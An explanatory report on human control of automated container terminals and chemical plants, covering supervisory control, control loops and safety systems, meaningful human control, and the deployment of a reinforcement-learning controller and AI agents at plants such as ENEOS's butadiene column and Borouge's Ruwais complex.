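# Human control of automated container terminals and process plants

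## What does it mean to be in control of a port or a process plant?

A container terminal is the part of a port where cranes move standard steel boxes between ships, trucks and trains. A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, turns raw materials into products by heating, mixing, separating and reacting them in connected vessels. For decades, automatic equipment has done much of the moment-to-moment work in both, while people supervise from a control room and step in when something goes wrong. Some companies are now adding learned controllers, which are programs trained on data or in simulation to choose actions, instead of following rules written by engineers.

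Being in control of a port or process plant has long meant supervising automatic equipment rather than operating every machine by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this supervisory control, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) restate its five parts in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*: the supervisor plans the task, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors the automatic action, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and oddities become familiar. The knowledge and skills a supervisor needs depend a good deal on the equipment.

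### One container, from ship to truck

The port company HHLA developed Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal in 2002 on unused land, planning for automation from the start. Work on an import container begins in planning software. *Towards a Digital Twin Modeling Method for Container Terminal Port* (2025) lists the decisions involved, including which vehicle takes which transport order and by what route, where each container goes in the yard, and in what order the cranes work. HHLA's own IT department wrote Altenwerder's software, which sends orders to the equipment over a mobile data link. Staff in a control station oversee it.

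A quay crane lifts the box off the ship. On the older cranes, described in HHLA's *That's how the CTA works*, a driver in a windowed cab operates the main trolley and adjusts by instinct for the ship's movement. The driver sets the box on a raised platform, where the twist locks (the fittings that secured it on board) are removed and its number is checked. A driverless second trolley then lowers the box onto a vehicle.

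HHLA is moving crane drivers in the Port of Hamburg from cabs to desks. By January 2026, about 70 had completed simulator training to become remote crane operators, who supervise or drive cranes using cameras and sensor data, according to HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026). Three remote-controlled quay cranes were in service by 1 April, when three more arrived for a gradual start by the end of the year. HHLA plans to replace all 14 quay cranes by 2030, according to its *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026). Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis mention in their text on port economics that one attraction of remote control is that one operator can control several cranes.

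The vehicle under the crane is an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless battery-powered carrier. Signals from about 17,000 transponders fix its position, and software calculates its route to one of 26 storage blocks. Two gantry cranes on rails serve each block, one small enough to pass beneath the other, and they stack the box in the slot the software assigned. When a truck comes to collect the box, cameras at the gate register the container traffic. Remote operators step in only at the handover point, where the crane loads the truck, according to HHLA's *Automation in Logistics*.

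*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes equipment as semi-automated if a person guides the container through the final inches, and as fully automated if nobody needs to. People also handle exceptions, which are events that automated equipment cannot resolve by itself. A few of the port officials and companies GAO interviewed added that rain or fog can block a camera's view when a driver in the crane might still see.

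Altenwerder is not typical. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that the International Transport Forum counted 53 terminals with some automation in 2021, about 4% of world capacity, and none with fully automated quay cranes. The dockworkers' federation ITF has since estimated that about 7% of container ports are highly automated. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the first is a share of capacity and the second is a share of ports.

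### One control loop, and what sits above it

The basic unit of control in a plant is the control loop. Suppose liquid flows into a vessel from upstream and leaves through a valve at the bottom, and the operators want the vessel half full. A sensor measures the pressure at the bottom, which gives the level. The reading goes to the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs the plant's routine control and alarms. The DCS compares the reading with the target, or set point, and calculates a new valve opening. An actuator moves the valve, the level changes, and the cycle starts again, often within a second.

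The usual rule for that calculation is PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

valve opening = base + Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the error, the measured level minus the set point. If Kp is 2 and the level is 54% against a set point of 50%, the first term opens the valve a further 8 percentage points. The second term keeps growing while any error remains, so it corrects for a lasting increase in the inflow. The third depends on how fast the level is changing. Engineers choose the three constants, and anyone who knows them can work out afterwards why the valve moved.

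A PID loop normally takes one measurement and moves one valve, yet opening this valve also sends more liquid to the next unit and may upset it. Advanced process control (APC) coordinates several loops, usually with a model that predicts how the process will respond. In the common version the program searches at each step for the series of moves that gives the lowest total of

(predicted errors)² + penalty × (size of moves)²

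while keeping temperatures, pressures and flows within set limits. It makes the first move only, typically by changing the set points of the PID loops, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

If the level keeps rising, the DCS raises an alarm, for example at 80%. The board operator, who monitors and adjusts the process from a control room console, then has to notice the alarm, find the cause and respond, because the alarm itself doesn't move any valves. The board operator can change the set point, switch the loop to manual and position the valve directly, or radio an outside operator, who works on the equipment in the field, to turn a valve by hand.

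If none of that succeeds, an interlock acts at perhaps 90%. An interlock is an automatic protective action triggered when a measurement leaves its permitted range; here it might stop the feed pump. Many interlocks run inside the DCS and share its sensors, so a single bad level reading could defeat the control loop, the alarm and the interlock together. The safety instrumented system (SIS) therefore has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state, in this case at 95%. Relief valves and containment walls provide further protection if the SIS fails. Engineers calculate how much risk each safeguard removes, and these calculations depend on the safeguards failing independently.

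In this vessel, human control of an upset is limited to what the operator can do between 80% and 90%. Below that range the automatic control normally needs no help, and above it the protection acts automatically.

### Where learned controllers fit

PID loops and interlocks are programmed automation, in which an engineer has specified what happens for each reading. APC is model-based optimisation. Its model may contain numbers fitted to plant data, but engineers wrote the objective and the limits, and they can inspect all of them. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from training. The rule might be a neural network, whose many adjusted numbers turn measurements into valve positions. Engineers can test such a rule in thousands of situations, but they generally cannot tell from the numbers why it made a particular move, the way they can from the PID formula.

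In ports, AI has so far gone mostly into planning and prediction. Bylett's *AI commercial returns questioned* (2026), in the magazine Port Strategy, reports on a survey of 103 industry experts by Boston Consulting Group and the Terminal Industry Committee 4.0, which found that the popular uses were document processing, crane maintenance, cargo planning and equipment dispatch. Of the companies replying, 62% were using or exploring AI to extract information from shipping documents, and 48% to predict maintenance needs. At Burchardkai, another Hamburg terminal, AI helps to predict the best storage position for a container, while remote operators load the trucks by video, according to HHLA's *The crane thinks for itself*. AI's record in yard planning, good or bad, is weak evidence about plants, because a poor storage prediction leads to some extra crane moves, while a poor action by a learned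 controller on a reactor's cooling valve could do far more harm.

Human control depends as much on how the program connects to the equipment as on how the program came about. In advisory mode, the controller recommends an action and a person decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, the controller acts on the equipment without anyone approving each action. Advisory mode often leaves a person in control, but an operator who accepts a recommendation every few minutes, without the time or information to question it, does little more than relay the controller's recommendations to the equipment.

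### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have worked on that difficulty, mostly with weapons in mind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the observation that a person can be "in the loop", and can even cause things to happen, without controlling them. For example, somebody may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The paper draws on theories of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is that person's own. It adapts this idea into two necessary conditions for a system of people and machines.

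The first condition is tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also do so in circumstances that have not occurred, so good results so far do not show that a system meets the condition. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. By analogy, a learned controller could perform well for a year by relying on a pattern that merely accompanied the condition the engineers cared about, then fail when the two no longer occurred together.

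Some reasons are also more distant from an action than others. Baum and colleagues cite a self-driving car that brakes and merges faultlessly but does not respond to its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Such distant reasons are common in process plants. For example, when a pump has begun to vibrate, the crew may want to run it gently until a repair on Friday. The shift log and the crew's memory hold that reason, but a controller will respond to it only if someone lowers the flow limit.

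The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design or operate the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition. The same could happen with a software supplier and a board operator, although this is an inference from the weapons example.

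On this account, people can control a system without being closely involved in its operation. A closed-loop controller could be under meaningful human control if its behaviour tracks the right reasons and someone suitable understands it, while an advisory system could fail to meet either condition. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and automated terminals already do something similar by keeping people away from moving equipment.

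The account does not settle whose reasons count when a shipping line wants speed and a truck driver wants a slower crane. It also allows that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Applying the account to the design of a system is not easy either. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper that builds on it, treats tracking and tracing as high-level requirements and notes that general system properties for putting them into practice were still missing.

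### Five practical conditions, and a tank

Work on human oversight of AI, which the law in some places now demands, gets closer to the control room. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires four things of an overseer: causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add operational detail, asking among other things whether overseers have permission and skill to act, whether signals reach them early enough, and whether the intervention is feasible at that moment. For a terminal or a plant these reduce to five conditions:

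- authority to intervene, which the person can use without waiting for someone else's consent;
- true information about what the equipment and the process are doing;
- enough time between the first usable sign of trouble and the harm;
- current skill, meaning that the person could carry out the intervention today;
- a means of intervention that works when used.

Causal power is split into two conditions here because an operator can lack permission to act even when the valve works, and vice versa. Self-control isn't listed separately because a lapse in attention is already counted as lost time. Intentions matter too, but in industry the usual threat to them is pressure to keep producing. An operator who expects punishment for every shutdown has only formal authority to order one.

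A storage tank shows why all five are necessary. Suppose it is 12 metres high with a floor area of 100 square metres, and liquid enters at 300 cubic metres an hour. The level rises 3 metres an hour, or 5 centimetres a minute. A high-level alarm sounds at 11 metres, 20 minutes before the tank overflows, and a stop button on the console closes the inlet valve within one minute. The board operator therefore appears to have enough time to stay in control.

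An operator with a working button can still fail to stop a tank from overflowing. If the level gauge sticks at 9 metres, the alarm never sounds and the screen shows plenty of room, so the operator has no reason to press the button. If the gauge works but the alarm arrives in an alarm flood, a period when alarms come faster than anyone can deal with them, the operator may not get to it for 25 minutes, by which time the tank has been overflowing for five. Even if the operator presses the button in time, the valve may have seized.

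A lack of authority or skill can leave an operator just as unable to act. The site's rules may require a supervisor's consent to interrupt a delivery, and the supervisor may not answer the phone. Or closing the inlet while the pump is running could cause a damaging rise in pressure, so the operator should first open the line to a second tank, a procedure they last practised four years ago.

Every version has a stop button. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls the seized valve a "pseudo-option" and distinguishes it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. The distinction is useful in industry because almost every stop costs money, and an expensive stop still gives the operator control if it works and the operator is allowed to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing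 harm but unable to prevent it.

### A stopped crane and a stopped reactor

The effect of a stop differs greatly between the two industries. At Burchardkai, someone accidentally crossed a light-beam sensor and set off an emergency stop in the storage yard. The technology operator on duty silenced the alarm, waited for a colleague on the spot to give the all-clear, and released the track. The stopped crane did no harm in the meantime. A stop can be awkward if it leaves a load hanging in a high wind, for example, but a container on the ground stays where it is. A remote operator who is unsure what is happening can usually stop first and find out afterwards.

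A chemical process may continue when the machinery stops. Some reactions give off heat, and if the cooling pump stops, the temperature rises, the reaction speeds up and it gives off heat even faster. Upstream units keep producing liquid that has to go somewhere. Some materials solidify in the pipes as they cool. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance what safe state the safety instrumented system (SIS) should bring about for each unit, perhaps with the feed shut, the cooling water running and a vent open.

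The board operator therefore often can't start by stopping the equipment with little harm, as a crane operator can, and needs good information and practised skill before changing anything. Switching off a learned controller raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The valves still need positions a second later, so PID loops or a person must be ready to set them.

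## How does a learned controller run a chemical plant?

A learned controller has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since early 2022. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the synthetic rubber business of the chemical company JSR until April of that year. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the plant's distributed control system (DCS), trained the controller with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a method it developed in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

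### Two valves that needed a person

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by boiling point. Heat vaporises the substance with the lower boiling point, and the vapour rises while the rest stays liquid. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the separation has to be precise. Some of the heat is waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money.

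The operators wanted to keep the liquid level steady, because swings in the level harm the product, and to use as much waste heat as possible. These aims conflicted because changing the heat supply changes how much liquid boils away, which moves the level. Rain and snow also upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk in which ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura said operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes.

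PID control suits one measurement with one set point. The goal of "as much waste heat as possible" gives no set point, and the best position for one valve depends on the other valve, the feed and the weather. Yokogawa (2022), announcing its first results, adds that PID performs poorly with multiple outside disturbances and with frequent changes of target.

Advanced process control (APC) looks like a better fit, since it can coordinate both valves and weigh steam against level in its objective. Companies use it on many distillation columns, but Yokogawa says it responds poorly to rapid vaporisation, major changes in the raw material and changes in the machinery. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the valves with both the distributed control system (DCS) and APC. They don't describe the APC design or how far it fell short, so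 it is hard to tell whether a better model would have been enough.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, so nobody has to supply the right valve position for each situation. At each step, the program receives a state (the readings that describe the process) and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, training changes the program's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward.

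For this column, the state includes process readings such as the liquid level. It also includes the outdoor temperature, as the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). An action is a setting for the two valves. The reward has to express what the operators were trying to achieve. Yokogawa's announcements give the aims without a formula, but a simple version could be

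reward = −(a × level error) − (b × steam flow)

where engineers choose the weights a and b. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. A level 3 points off target with 2 tonnes of steam an hour scores −7, while a level 1 point off with 4 tonnes scores −9, so training would favour saving steam. If the engineers raise a to 3, the scores become −13 and −11, and training would favour the steadier level. A real formula would also need something for product quality.

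In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, whose laboratory at Nara developed the method with Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building process knowledge closely into it. The people in charge also use the reward to specify what matters to them.

### From the Bellman equation to dynamic policy programming

An action can score well now and cause trouble later, so training has to look past the next reward. The Bellman equation does this by defining the value of a state in terms of the states that may follow it:

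V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With the original weights, the two outcomes above score −7 for cutting the steam and −9 for keeping it on. Cutting the steam leaves the level drifting away from its target, a state worth −80, while keeping it on leads to a steadier state worth −70. If γ is 0.9, cutting is worth −7 + 0.9 × (−80) = −79, and keeping is worth −9 + 0.9 × (−70) = −72. Keeping the steam on is therefore better, although its immediate reward is lower.

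In practice nobody knows the probabilities or the values exactly. Training estimates them from a limited number of runs, and a few unlucky runs can make a bad action look good. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, dealt with this by making the policy change gradually. They started from the Bellman equation and subtracted a penalty for departing from the previous policy:

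(1/η) × log( new probability of the action / old probability of the action )

A small η makes the penalty large. From this they derived a method that stores a preference Ψ(s, a) for every action in every state and updates it in rounds:

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′) − M(s)

M(s) is the average preference in state s, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. The policy itself comes from the preferences:

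probability of a in s = exp(η × Ψ(s, a)) / Σ exp(η × Ψ(s, a′))

Suppose both actions start with a preference of −75, so that each has a probability of 50%, and M for the two following states is −80 and −70 as before. After one round, the preference for cutting the steam is −75 − 7 − 72 + 75 = −79, and the preference for keeping it on is −72. With η at 0.1, the probability of keeping the steam on rises to 67%. If M for the following states stays the same, the gap of 7 doubles in the next round and the probability reaches 80%.

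Now suppose unlucky runs in a third round make cutting the steam look better by 7. The accumulated gap shrinks from 14 to 7, and the probability of keeping the steam on drops back to 67%, which still makes it the more likely choice. A method that used only the latest estimate would have switched to cutting. Azar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The bound on their method's loss depends on the average of the errors across all rounds, while the bounds for two standard methods depend on the largest error.

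Averaging removes only random errors. If the simulator understates how fast rain cools the column, it does so in every run, and averaging does not correct it. The gradual change happens between rounds of training, so it does not make the finished controller move the valves gently.

### What "kernel" and "factorial" add

A table of preferences soon becomes too big to fill. Six readings, each divided into ten bands, make a million states, and most of them would never come up in training. The program can instead use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, to estimate the preference for an action in a new state from what happened in similar states during training. Matsubara's group first built a kernel version of dynamic policy programming for robots with many joints.

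"Factorial" refers to the actions. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have almost ten million. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) split the combined choice into smaller ones. If it splits completely, into one choice per valve, ten valves need only 50 preferences in each state. Presumably, though, training may then miss some moves that work well only in combination. At Yokkaichi the split matters less because 25 combinations are manageable without it.

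Zhu and colleagues tested a close relative of FKDPP, which approximates the kernel faster, on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), which used the same plant model, describes eight connected sections, recycling of two raw materials, and 36 malfunction scenarios, including pump failures and heavy rain. The learned controller raised output, ran stably, and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. Such methods can need a lot of adjustment to their training settings before they work well. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) presents a version meant to keep improving even when those settings are poor.

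Yokogawa also tried the kernel method on real equipment, without the factorial part. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used a training rig in which water runs down through three tanks. The controller had to hold the lowest tank at 30% by moving a valve that feeds the highest one, so each move took effect only after a delay. It read three levels, two flows and the valve position, and every two seconds it changed the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was

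R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

which gives 3 points a step at the target and none when the tank is empty. Training took 30 trials of 200 steps, or about four hours in all.

With one reading per step, the learned controller never settled reliably. With four, which showed how the levels were changing, it settled in 82 seconds, while a PID loop took 208. The learned controller opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the water reached 30%. The PID loop overshot but then averaged 29.96%, closer to the target than the learned controller's 31.36%. The team had tuned the PID loop with a 1942 method known for causing overshoot, so a carefully tuned one would probably have come closer to the learned controller's settling time.

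### From simulator to closed loop

The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry and finished its first closed-loop test 18 months later. Gopalakrishnan says a deployment usually takes one to two years.

Engineers first built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information and, according to Control Global, actual plant data. The controller learned by trial and error in the simulator, where a bad move does no harm. But it could learn only what the engineers had built into the simulator, so the next stage compared the result with the real plant.

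In the engineering review, the team ran the controller against past operating data to check its stability and see how it would have responded to problems. They then fed it live data and checked whether the product would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Control Global, the team retrained the controller if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. This let people who knew the column reject a strange policy before the controller operated any valves.

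The model then spent six months in advisory mode, and the operators typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS. If the recommendations came as often as the old adjustments, every 15 minutes, the operators saw about 17,500 of them. That interval may have given them enough time to review the recommendations rather than just relay them. Sakura said the long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

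Only closed-loop operation can show how a controller follows up its own odd moves. In advisory mode, when an operator rejects an odd recommendation, the column never reaches the condition the move would have caused, so nobody finds out what the controller would have done next.

In closed loop, rule-based limits restricted what the controller could do. For example, a limit might hold a valve at 60% open when the controller's output is 70%. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed in service separately from the controller, so that a fault in it would not disable them. The team also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned, and operators could switch the controller off and return to normal DCS operation.

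### Thirty-five days, then four years

The first closed-loop test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, the controller set the two valves throughout, with no manual takeover and no off-specification butadiene. The operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

The operators were somewhat uneasy with the AI. In Yokogawa's interview, one staff member remembers several calls from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the AI, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. A colleague said that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI". So the operators were able to stop it, but some weren't sure they were allowed to. Human control depends partly on operators having the authority to intervene without asking. A test that aims for an unbroken run also gives everyone a reason not to stop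 the AI, which may partly explain the 840 hours.

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and ran for almost another year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that levels stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C between summer and winter, and Control Global adds that the feed's composition changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system at the end of March 2023.

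Yokogawa's accounts differ about the model used after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The interview article reports that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old version would have worked but the team had a better one ready. Still, people had used data from the first run to revise the model that ran during the good year, so that year is weaker evidence that a model can keep working without revision when a plant changes.

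The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The announcement gives only the percentage, so the figures in this example are invented. If maintaining the level used 10 of the column's 25 tonnes of steam an hour, a 40% cut would save 4 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the column's steam.

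The level stayed within about 5% of its target, and at the time of the interview the staff hoped to reduce that to 2%. They said they now had 100% confidence in the controller and that people could learn new techniques by watching it. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" as a benefit of FKDPP, but the staff's confidence seems to come more from the results they have seen than from being able to explain each move. The operators no longer make the adjustments themselves, so they get less practice at them.

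Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without any problems related to the model.

### What the comparison leaves out

Everything known about the column's performance comes from the companies that built or bought the controller. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global report and bases its claim that the 2022 test was a world first on its own survey. Still, ENEOS Materials pays for the steam and would have little reason to keep a controller that wasted it, so its four years of use are decent evidence that the system is worth having. They are weaker evidence for the size of the saving, because the accounts do not report how the feed, the production rate and the weather differed between the periods they compare.

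Four years without a fault is also a short record for judging rare failures. If the model caused three faults every four years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first four. The record covers only two valves on one column, which the team chose because it needed constant attention and had good data.

The bigger limitation is that the company compared the controller with people working by hand. One of the staff pointed out that FKDPP can operate two valves at the same time, which a human cannot. APC can also do this. Any automatic controller that moved both valves together, day and night, would have had much of the same advantage over an operator who stepped in every 15 minutes. The 40% is the gain from automating the job, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it required a learned controller.

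The evidence on this is thin. The staff's failed attempts with APC suggest that the job was hard for conventional methods, while the vinyl acetate study found that the learned and model-based controllers performed about equally, though only in simulation. The two approaches are also more alike than they can seem. Yokogawa presents FKDPP as a way to avoid the limits of APC's models, but the team still had to build a model of the column to train it. The approaches differ in when the computer searches for the best moves. APC does this while the plant is running, so its model has to be simple enough to solve at every step. Reinforcement learning does most of the searching beforehand, which allows a more complicated simulator but leaves engineers with a policy that is harder to inspect.

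A fair test would give a good APC team the same data and the same 18 months, then alternate its controller with the learned one on the column every few weeks. Researchers already make similar comparisons in simulation. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), for example, adds reinforcement learning to a predictive controller and compares it with ordinary predictive control on a standard model of a chemical reactor. A company has less incentive to run such a trial on its plant once it has a controller that works.

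Sakura recommends learned control for problems that PID and APC have not solved, and does not suggest replacing them where they work well.

### Larger units

Other companies have since put AI systems in charge of larger parts of plants. In October 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several FKDPP controllers were working together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers run the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas by washing it with a solution of chemicals called amines. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a process much like Yokkaichi's, in which the controllers were trained on a simulator, reviewed, and then connected to the existing control system. The companies extended AI control section by section in three phases. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's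 Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

Each coordinated controller changes the conditions the others work in, so reviewing them separately could miss problems they cause together. Adding one section of the plant at a time helps because engineers can see what changed.

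ENEOS Corporation, which bought JSR's rubber business, runs two large systems at its Kawasaki refinery that it developed with the AI company Preferred Networks. One has operated a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023 (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation*, 2023) and uses 363 sensors for its predictions (Asian Downstream Insights, *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation*). The other has operated a crude oil distillation unit, which makes the first separation of the crude, since January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). It monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the number of sensors to monitor as 930.

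Controlling thirteen valves on a crude unit is a much bigger job than controlling two on a purification column, and far more of the refinery depends on the crude unit. The companies again report better economy and efficiency than manual operation, so the Kawasaki results have the same gap as the Yokkaichi ones. They also call the system "AI" without saying which part was learned. It could be a fully learned controller, or it could combine learned predictions with an engineer-written rule for choosing actions. In the second case, engineers could inspect the rule, much as they can with APC.

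Yokogawa is now making the technology easier to buy. Since 19 November 2026 it has sold a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control as a standard function (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). It also offers FKDPP for small stand-alone industrial controllers, with an online training service. On the product page, Yokogawa warns that training "does not guarantee the generation of the best control model" and that results depend on the equipment and the quality of the data. The service's simulator handles only one input and one output, so a customer with a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where two valves affect the same level, would have to supply a separate simulator.

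## What may AI agents do in a control room?

Several companies now sell or test AI agents to deal with abnormal plant behaviour, a job that automatic controllers have mostly left to operators. These agents are programs that work out what is happening in the plant, choose a response, and either recommend it or carry it out. Vimal Kapur, chief executive of the automation company Honeywell, argues that people need the help. He says that refineries, hospitals and data centres run themselves "maybe 95%", and that the people handling the rest can't keep up with such complex systems (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

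### From adjusting valves to diagnosing faults

The controller on the ENEOS column always moves the same two valves, whereas an agent for abnormal situations must first work out what is wrong. Suppose a gauge shows pressure rising in a vessel. The cause could be a blocked outlet, a loss of cooling or a fault in the gauge itself. Cutting the feed helps if the outlet is blocked, but if only the gauge is faulty, it disrupts a unit that was running normally. The agent therefore takes over the operator's judgement about the cause as well as the adjustment.

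There is also much less data to train it on. A valve controller makes thousands of adjustments a year, and the effect of each soon shows up in the readings. Serious upsets may happen only a few times a year, and no two are quite alike, so training would depend even more than at Yokkaichi on what engineers had built into a simulator.

Honeywell divides the work among several agents in Experion Cognition, an add-on to its DCS. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes a sensor malfunction agent that looks for readings that have frozen or drifted but set off no alarm because they are still within their permitted range. A process anomaly agent uses machine learning on past data to find unusual patterns across connected units. A process condition agent follows fixed rules.

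People supply most of the responses. A small language model turns the site's written procedures into automated instructions, and where no procedure exists, it prompts engineers to set out the steps. Colin Hams, who manages the product, said the system doesn't generate these instructions while the plant is running, because AI can hallucinate problems. He said the plant's own experts verify every situation first.

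Having experts approve responses in advance is a sensible precaution, but the agent's diagnosis remains the weak point. When experts approve a response to a blocked outlet, they can't check whether the outlet will really be blocked when the agent later reports it.

### The trials at Ruwais

In June 2025 the plastics producer Borouge announced a trial with Honeywell that was meant to lead to the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation, according to Indian Chemical News' *Borouge, Honeywell collaborate for AI-powered autonomous operations* (2025). The trials took place that year on a cracker at Borouge's large complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Crackers heat hydrocarbons until they break into smaller molecules such as ethylene. Middle East AI News' *Borouge completes AI autonomous operations proof of concept* adds that Yokogawa was working on a separate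 project at another cracker at the complex.

Borouge announced on 7 January 2026 that the trials had succeeded. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the results from live production "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These are projections, and Borouge has not published the measurements behind them. A fall in downtime would be especially hard to establish in a single year. If a unit averages three unplanned shutdowns a year, and they happen independently, it will have two or fewer in about four years out of ten by chance.

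When Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition on 9 June 2026, it said that "in multiple pilots" the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents (Honeywell, 2026). It did not say that any of these pilots took place at Borouge. *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) had reported the same figure in March, from pilots at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. Those pilots used Experion Operations Assistant, an advisory tool that is now part of Cognition. The figure therefore probably describes warnings to operators and does not measure how well the agents at Ruwais acted.

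Honeywell planned to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter of 2026. It doesn't seem to have announced a release since then, and Borouge doesn't seem to have announced permanent use.

### Approved by whom, and when?

Honeywell and Borouge have not published which actions the agents took at Ruwais without an operator's approval. Ford (2026) comes closest in the Honeywell article *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, writing that an agent "autonomously identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight" and describing this as closed-loop operation. But Ford doesn't list the corrections or say how often operators stepped in. The description would fit an agent that replaced one bad temperature reading or one that cut the feed to a furnace. Ford recommends that companies write explicit rules for what AI may recommend, what it may execute and when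 people take precedence. Borouge's own rules, if it published them, would largely show which actions its agents may take without approval.

Honeywell's accounts of the product are not much clearer. *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (Control Global, 2026) quotes a Honeywell director as saying that the software makes changes "OK'd by the user", who can pause it and review what it is about to do. *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (Control Global, 2026), from the same conference, reports that the first release can also "autonomously execute approved actions".

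People can approve an AI agent's actions at different times. An operator may approve one action just before it happens, or give a standing instruction. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user could tell the assistant to reduce a feed rate if a temperature reached a certain value, and the assistant asked for confirmation. An expert may also approve a whole type of response months ahead, so the operator on shift might learn of an action only afterwards.

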